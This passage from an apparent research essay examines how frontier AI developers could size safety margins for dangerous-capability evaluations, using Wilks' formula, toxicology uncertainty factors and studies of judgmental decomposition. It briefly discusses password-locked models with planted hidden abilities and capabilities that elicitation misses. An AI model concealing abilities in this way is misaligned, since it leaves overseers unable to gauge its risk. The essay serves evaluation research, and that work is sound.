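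The enhancement cases are the weakest. Five of the eight are the undated leaderboard comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected. The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues adds fourteen techniques, but it compares models with and without a technique instead of following one model over time. It used only general benchmarks and had too little data to calculate a gain for two of the techniques.

Cyber is the only dangerous domain with much data. For weapons, the closest source is *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which estimated how much more dangerous open models become without their safeguards. However, it covered only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and measured ability with harmless questions because the team could not release a dataset containing instructions for weapons. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studied how test formats and scaffolds change measured safety,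 names chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tests as the most urgent extension of its work.

### Why 59 cases

Suppose a developer wants a shortfall allowance big enough for 95% of models, and doesn't want to assume any particular shape for the distribution. It can collect past shortfalls and use the largest. This fails only if every case in the record lies below the true 95th percentile. A randomly chosen case lies below it with probability 0.95, so *n* independent cases all do with probability 0.95 to the power *n*. To be 95% confident in the allowance, the developer needs

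$$0.95^n \le 0.05$$

With 58 cases the left side is 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.0485, so the developer needs 59.

This is Wilks' formula. OpenTURNS's *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks' method*, part of the documentation for a statistics library, gives the same 59 cases, or 93 if the developer uses the second-largest case, which would keep it from basing its allowance on one freak measurement. The method has become popular in the nuclear industry because it is simple and fits existing regulation, according to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories. But nuclear analysts get their cases by running a computer simulation with new random inputs until they have 59, and an AI developer can't produce more frontier models that way.

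The nineteen earlier models that would be enough to set an enhancement allowance give a weaker guarantee. The one-in-twenty risk that the allowance is too small is an average over all the records a developer might have collected, and the record it actually has may contain unusually small values. With nineteen cases, there is a 38% chance that the largest falls below the 95th percentile.

The existing records can bound only percentiles well below the 95th. With 95% confidence, the largest of 21 shortfalls bounds the 87th percentile, the largest of eight enhancement gains bounds the 69th, and the largest of four growth errors bounds the 47th, which is below the median.

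Assuming a normal distribution helps, but the allowance is still large. With four cases, a developer that wants 95% confidence of covering 95% of models has to allow about 5.1 standard deviations above the average. The growth errors have a standard deviation of 0.49 doublings, so the allowance for them is 2.5 doublings, about twice the 1.3 that gave a one-in-twenty risk on average. Adding the 1.5 doublings of expected growth gives 4.0 doublings, or a factor of 16 for growth alone.

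This problem mostly does not apply to noise. A test score is an average over many tasks, and such averages roughly follow a normal distribution, so 79 families are enough to estimate a standard error unless the model passes nearly every task.

### Fewer cases than there seem to be

All of these figures assume independent cases. Of the five models that Starace compared, three came from Anthropic, and all six in McFadyen and colleagues' comparison came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Models from one company probably share training data and methods, so a scaffold that suits one is likely to suit its siblings. If *n* cases fall into groups of *m*, and cases in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth roughly this many independent ones:

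$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Sixty models, twelve from each of five companies, provide about as much information as nine independent models if the correlation between models from the same company is 0.5. The formula behind this estimate is exact for an average but only a guide for extremes. With nine independent cases instead of 60, the developer's confidence that the largest observed value is at or above the 95th percentile drops from 95% to 37%.

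Teams that share methods, such as a public scaffold, can all miss the same ability. Collecting more of their results then makes the estimate look more certain without reducing the error.

### Old models and hidden results

Early cases would also become outdated before enough had been collected. A company that releases four major models a year would need almost 15 years to collect 59 cases. Five such companies that pooled their results would need about three years, but time horizons that double every four months grow about 500-fold in that period. The oldest cases would describe models that do not resemble the one being assessed, and their shortfalls would be smaller than its own because newer models gain more from large token budgets.

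Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its test suite as nearly saturated, even though METR had enlarged it in January. METR also warns that, because of its limited capacity, it may take some time to measure a new model or may skip a release entirely.

In biology and parts of cybersecurity, developers have good reason to withhold detailed results, because describing how evaluators brought out a dangerous ability could help an attacker. Without those details, outsiders cannot count or check the cases.

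Data on a model's true capability level are the hardest to get. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but if a developer estimates that a model falls one doubling short of helping a novice make a weapon, later events are unlikely to confirm it. If no one makes a weapon with the model's help, safeguards may have stopped people from trying, or attackers may have failed for other reasons. People can learn whether someone later gets a higher score from the same model, but only if testing continues.

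### Gathering more data, and what it would cost

The most direct remedy is to retest old models on a schedule, with the same tasks each time. METR's January re-estimate of 14 models does not serve this purpose, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the changes in their scores mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

The token cost of retesting old models looks affordable. METR's suite needs about 1,370 runs per model, so at the $10 that AISI paid for an average hacking run, one evaluation would cost about $14,000. Retesting 20 old models twice a year would cost around $550,000. Staff time is the tighter limit, because each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so 40 would take at least 40 to 80 weeks. Retesting would also add more data points for each model but no new models to the sample, and developers would have to keep the old models available.

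Developers could also pool their forecasts and what they later found. Each entry would record the predicted capability, the date, the elicitation evaluators used, and the best score anyone has obtained since. The elicitation matters because, as *Frontier Lag* argues, a claim about ability that omits it describes only one test setup. Developers could share the size of each error instead of the results behind it, because an attacker would learn very little from knowing that a forecast was 0.6 doublings too low.

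The main difficulty is that a company has reason to leave out its worst forecasting errors, so it would have to register each forecast before anyone knew the outcome. The law might also discourage companies from publishing forecasts. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework, and that what counts as a violation is unclear. A developer might worry that a published forecast would be used as evidence against it. Lawmakers could remove that worry by stating that an honest forecasting error is not a violation.

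Researchers can produce as many cases as they are willing to train by planting abilities in models, as with the password-locked models, and they know the true level in each. If a team unlocked 59 out of 59 such models, it could be 95% confident of failing on fewer than 5% of similar ones. However, that bound covers only similar models, and 59 models locked with the same recipe are close to one case repeated. Varying the recipe, the model's size and the hidden skill would help, but at frontier scale that would take computing time and staff that a company would rather spend on its next model.

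The cheapest option is to pool estimates across domains and borrow from cyber and software for biology. For a domain that has a few cases of its own, a standard method weights its own average by

$$w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

and gives the remaining weight to the average across domains. Here *σ* is the scatter between models within a domain, and *τ* is the scatter between domains. A domain with no cases gets a weight of zero and relies entirely on the others.

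Suppose the typical shortfalls in three domains are 0.3, 0.8 and 2.2 doublings, and a developer pools them to estimate the shortfall in a fourth, biology. The average is 1.1, but the domains are so few and differ so much that the one-in-twenty upper limit for biology is about 4.4 doublings, more than the whole 20x buffer. Pooling takes almost no effort, but with three domains it gives a developer almost no information. It becomes useful only when there are many domains or when they turn out to be alike.

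### How toxicologists split a factor of 100

Toxicologists also need safety margins for thousands of chemicals but have good data on only a few. To set a safe daily intake, they usually find the highest dose that does no observable harm to animals and divide it by 100. A US Food and Drug Administration team proposed the factor of 100, which was arbitrary, according to Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*. Toxicologists later treated it as the product of two factors of ten, one for differences between animals and people and the other for differences among people.

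The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors for Interspecies Differences and Human Variability* (2005) further divides the tenfold animal-to-human allowance into 4.0 for toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a chemical) and 2.5 for toxicodynamics (how the tissues react to it). The 4.0 roughly matches the difference between rats and people in heart output and in blood flow to the liver and kidneys. The tenfold allowance for variability among people is divided evenly, with 3.16 for each.

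Each part is a default that assessors use until they have adequate data on the chemical, which can come from one good study. If studies show that the same dose gives people only twice the internal exposure it gives rats, assessors replace the 4.0 with 2 and leave the other three parts unchanged, so the total falls from 100 to 50. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the same division and tells its assessors to look for reliable data before using defaults.

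Data can also show that a default factor is too low. A review of international practice, *Evolution of chemical-specific adjustment factors (CSAF) based on recent international experience* (2017), reports that EPA's 2016 assessment of PFOA, a long-lasting industrial chemical, implied a toxicokinetic factor of 189, about 47 times the default of 4.

The same review found more than 100 data-based factors, but only 34 came from regulators, and no regulator had produced one specifically for differences in how people's tissues react. Six organisations reported failed attempts. WHO had predicted in 2005 that the necessary data would be missing "in the vast majority of cases".

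Andrew Renwick, the toxicologist who proposed the default division, worked from a small set of chemicals that were mostly medicines. Martin and colleagues report that he conceded his data would support a factor of ten for toxicokinetics alone, and that he chose values that multiplied to 100 to avoid reassessing every chemical. Structural engineers similarly tuned their partial factors to older buildings. Later data on 63 cancer drugs cast more doubt on the defaults. The toxic dose in mice was typically 8 times the dose people could tolerate, and for one drug in twenty it was more than 51 times. Sixty-three cases pass the 59-case test, but cancer drugs don't represent all chemicals, just as coding tasks don't represent all dangerous abilities.

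### Defaults for AI

The replacement rule would transfer well. A regulator could set a default for each of the four allowances without waiting for 59 cases, and let developers replace any default with adequate measurements. If the default for shortfall were two doublings, a developer that had raised its budgets, tried several scaffolds and found little left to gain might use half a doubling, while one whose curve was still rising might have to use three.

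WHO's rules about evidence would also carry over to AI. WHO considers data quality critical when the total factor falls below the usual default, but it suggests considering a higher factor even when assessors haven't identified which form of the chemical does the harm. An AI regulator could likewise ask for more evidence to shrink an allowance than to enlarge it. WHO also warns about overlap. Some toxicokinetic models include reactions inside the target tissue, which belong to toxicodynamics, so assessors who use one have to reconsider the toxicodynamic default. Similarly, a developer that replaced its shortfall allowance with a test using unreleased tools would have to revise its enhancement allowance, because the two would overlap.

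But the defaults in toxicology rest on physiology, such as a rat's heart output, which doesn't change from year to year. AI has no comparable constant. A default for growth that was right in early 2025 would have been too small by that summer, so AI defaults would need expiry dates.

Toxicologists can also measure how people process a chemical by giving volunteers a tiny, harmless dose, because at low concentrations the body handles a chemical the same way whatever the dose. The closest AI equivalent is a harmless proxy task, but nobody has shown that results on such tasks scale up to weapons in any fixed way. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* acknowledges that its harmless questions may overstate what a model could do with dangerous ones.

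The incentive to collect data would be stronger in AI than in toxicology, where the amount of data often depends on a chemical's economic importance. Frontier models are worth a great deal to their developers, so a default allowance that delayed a release would quickly attract money for better measurements, but also pressure for them to come out low.

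## Whether split estimates beat one overall judgement

Until developers collect enough data, experts have to judge most of the allowances, especially those for elicitation shortfall and post-release enhancement. Splitting the buffer then makes it more accurate only if people judge its four parts better than they judge the total. Researchers have tested this with quantities whose true values they could check afterwards, and the results are mixed.

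### When splitting a guess improves it

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some guessed each quantity directly. Others estimated several parts that multiply to give the answer, as one might estimate yearly shoe production from the population and the pairs each person buys. The researchers scored each guess by its error ratio, which is how many times too high or too low it was, so a perfect guess scores 1. The table gives the average error ratios for seven of the ten quantities.

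| Quantity | Correct answer | One guess | Split guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
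| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or above and hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large quantities as about 20-fold, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a typical gain of about fourfold.

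A capability buffer doesn't fit neatly into either group. It is very uncertain, like the large quantities, but a factor of 20 is easier to grasp than four billion bushels. The closest matches in the table are bank failures and Argentine immigrants, which were small but uncertain, and splitting made the estimates of both worse. However, both splits started from the US population, which many people got badly wrong, and none of the four allowances uses a number like that.

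MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting works if people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole and if their errors aren't all in the same direction. When the parts are multiplied together, two estimates that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high, and four give a product that is more than twice the correct value.

For a buffer, the condition can be exact. Let *s* be the typical error, in doublings, when an expert judges the whole buffer at once, *e* the typical error for each of the four parts, and *ρ* the correlation between the errors in any two parts. The split estimate is more accurate when

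$$2e\sqrt{1+3\rho} < s$$

If an expert's overall judgement is typically wrong by 1.5 doublings, each part has to be accurate to within 0.75 doublings when the errors are independent, and to within 0.47 when their correlation is 0.5. The condition becomes easier to meet as data replace guesses. If the developer measures noise and only has to judge the other three parts, the limit at a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61 doublings. If it measures growth as well, the limit is 0.87. (These figures treat the measured parts as exact, which is generous to growth.)

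Splitting also made people a little less overconfident. Those who guessed directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. Those who split their estimates expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. The gap fell from 28.0 points to 23.6, entirely because people expected fewer of their answers to be that close. Less overconfidence would still help with a safety margin, since overconfident experts set margins too small.

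### Experts who agree, and rules that copy them

Experts who judge the same model separately will give different answers, and the spread shows how much the buffer depends on whom the developer asks. MacGregor and Armstrong measured spread as the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of guesses. For the wheat harvest, the top of that range was about 2,000 times the bottom when people guessed directly and about 8 times when they split the estimate. Splitting narrowed the range for four of the six large quantities and widened it for three of the four small ones. Their subjects had answered advertisements in a university newspaper, so the spread among AI evaluators could be quite different.

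Close agreement can also mislead. The middle half of the direct guesses for car accidents ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, but the true figure was 24.1 million. People who split the question gave a wider range, from 1.2 million to 63 million, which contained the true figure. A safety team whose members all name a similar overall buffer may likewise share a mistake.

A developer can remove some of the inconsistency by turning its experts' habits into a formula. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes fitting a statistical model to an expert's past forecasts and the information the expert used. The model applies the expert's rules the same way every time. Many studies found that such models made decisions similar to the experts', and in three studies they improved companies' production decisions.

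A developer could fit a formula like this to its evaluators' judgements of elicitation shortfall, using the token budget, the number of scaffolds tried and the slope of the last part of the curve. The developer would have few real models to fit it to, but evaluators could also judge hypothetical ones. The formula would copy any bias the evaluators share, so it would make their judgements more consistent but not better informed.

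### Why a list can inflate the total

Psychologists have a well-known reason to expect that a split margin will come out larger than an overall one. According to *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more likely. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is

$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

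where *s* is the support for each, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. Naming the parts of *A* usually raises its support, and naming the parts of *B* raises the support for *B*.

Suppose evaluators see three times as much support for "this model is below the threshold" as for "it is above", and so put the chance that it is above at 25%. Someone then lists four ways the score could be too low, and the support they see for "above" doubles. The judged chance rises to 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. If the evaluators also list reasons the score might overstate the model's ability, such as leaked test answers, the figure may fall back.

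Doctors' probability estimates for separate outcomes can add up to more than 100%. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 52 expert physicians about a patient admitted with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Only one outcome could happen, but the average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether a similar patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the two average estimates added up to 99%.

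Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, asked 115 people to judge a student's likely main subject from a course the student had taken. For 108 of them, the probabilities given to the possible subjects added up to more than 100%. The totals were higher still when the course suited all of the subjects. Similarly, an impressive demonstration of a new model might seem relevant to growth, shortfall and enhancement, and so could enlarge all three allowances in a buffer.

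In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, splitting one hypothesis into four equivalent ones more than doubled how likely auditors thought it was. Probabilities that add up to 164% are obviously wrong, but four allowances have no fixed total, so nobody would notice if splitting had inflated them. Because the auditors judged likelihoods and an allowance is a size, a developer can't simply halve a split buffer to correct for the inflation.

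But a larger total is sometimes better. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half assigned probabilities to two named illnesses and to "none of the above", which got 50%. The other half saw three more illnesses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Some doctors in the first group may have forgotten appendicitis. An expert who names one overall buffer can forget post-release enhancement in the same way.

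Listing examples can also lower a judgement. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, describes earlier work in which people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". The examples seem to have narrowed what people thought about. In the paper's four experiments, with 1,115 people in total, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were varied than when they were similar. Earlier studies found that the choice of examples also affects estimates of spending and of how long a task will take, which are quantities, like allowances.

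Evaluators might therefore allow less for "a better browser, a better debugger or any other enhancement" than for "a better browser, light fine-tuning, cheaper tokens or any other enhancement". A regulator could reduce this effect by giving every developer the same form. A developer can also test its own staff for the effect by asking one group to estimate the whole elicitation shortfall and another to give separate estimates for prompts, tools, fine-tuning and token budget. If the second group's total is much larger, the developer should find out whether the list reminded people of a real source of shortfall.

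### Lines that a reviewer can check and a developer can trim

Separate figures give an outside reviewer something specific to challenge. If a developer publishes an expected shortfall of 0.6 doublings, the reviewer can ask which token budgets and scaffolds the developer tried, or run the model with a larger token budget. Different specialists can also set different allowances, so an executive who wants a smaller buffer has to persuade several people.

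Naming a source may also lead people to act on it. Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache. 20% of the students recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% did when it also named four more serious conditions. Similarly, an evaluator who has to fill in a line for elicitation shortfall may be more likely to run another test.

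But a developer under commercial pressure could lower every estimate slightly. If it cut each expected size and standard deviation in the budget behind the 20x buffer by a fifth, the buffer would fall to 11x, and the true chance of crossing the threshold would rise from one in twenty to more than one in five. The shortfall's standard deviation, for example, would drop from 0.5 to 0.4, and no reviewer could show that 0.4 was wrong, because both figures are guesses.

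The trimming would probably be uneven, because the next model's score provides a check on the growth line and anyone with the raw results can recalculate the noise line. If the developer leaves those two alone and cuts the shortfall and enhancement lines by a third, the buffer still falls to about 13x. Reviewers should therefore check the total and the direction of changes as well as the individual lines. If each line were equally likely to rise or fall between assessments, and the lines moved independently, all four would fall together only one time in sixteen.

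A single judged margin is no safer in this respect, because someone can shrink it in one step. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic concerned overall judgements about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Separate allowances at least leave a record of what changed.

### A reserve for sources that nobody listed

An itemised budget can look complete when it isn't, so a reviewer may check every line carefully and never ask what is missing. The four allowances leave out uncertainty about where the threshold lies, errors in converting between units, and mistakes like the one in METR's curve-fitting software.

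A developer could add a fifth line, a reserve for everything unlisted, and make one named person responsible for it. Experts would probably make this line too small if they judged it as a whole. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) reports that people see less support for possibilities when several are packed into an unnamed remainder. The doctors' low figure for "none of the above" fits this pattern.

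The reserve needs rules as well, or it will turn into another undivided buffer. One doubling would raise the 20x buffer to 40x, which is more than the expected shortfall and only a little less than shortfall and enhancement together. The person in charge should have to write down the reserve's size and the reasons for it before seeing whether the model passes, and should not be able to use the reserve to make up for a trimmed line. If the same kind of mistake uses up the reserve twice, it should get its own line.

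Ideally, that person would not also be responsible for the release date. They could compare the itemised total with an overall judgement from experts who had not seen the separate items. MacGregor and Armstrong describe earlier research in which people given two estimates of the same quantity tended to settle somewhere between them. If one estimate is 10x and the other is 40x, the developer would learn more by finding out why they differ than by choosing 20x.

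### An experiment

Researchers could compare the methods directly by asking evaluators to set margins for newly tested models, then waiting until the next assessment to see what capability is found. They would randomly assign each evaluator to give one overall margin, four allowances, or four allowances and a reserve. Every evaluator would get the same file on each model, with its scores, the elicitation methods, the token budgets and the date of the next assessment. Each would give a best guess of the gap between the measured score and the highest capability anyone finds by that date, and a margin with a 95% chance of covering that gap.

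The researchers would register the answers, pay for retests with the newest tools, and test the developer's next model if the margin was meant to cover growth. Using older models would give quicker results, but evaluators may remember how those models turned out. Password-locked models would add cases where the researchers know the true shortfall.

Counting how often each margin was large enough would favour whoever gave the largest one. A standard scoring rule avoids this. If the margin is *w* doublings and the gap turns out to be *y*, the evaluator's penalty is

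$$L = \begin{cases} 0.95\,(y-w) & \text{if } y > w \\ 0.05\,(w-y) & \text{if } y \le w \end{cases}$$

If the gap is three doublings, an evaluator who allows two loses 0.95 points, one who allows four loses 0.05, and one who allows 20 loses 0.85. Evaluators get the lowest average penalty by giving a margin they believe has a 95% chance of being enough.

The number of models limits the experiment more than the number of evaluators. With eight models, the split method would have to do better on at least seven to get a result that chance would rarely produce (about one time in 28). With 20 models, which five companies might release in a year, 15 would be enough, provided the results for models from the same company were independent.

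This would compare accuracy among people with no stake in the answer, but companies have one. In a second stage, the researchers could pay half of the evaluators a bonus for every model that passes, then give all the margins to reviewers who don't know who was offered the bonus. Some reviewers would see only the total, and others would see the separate allowances. If the reviewers who saw the allowances were no better at spotting trimmed margins, the case for splitting as an aid to outside review would be much weaker.
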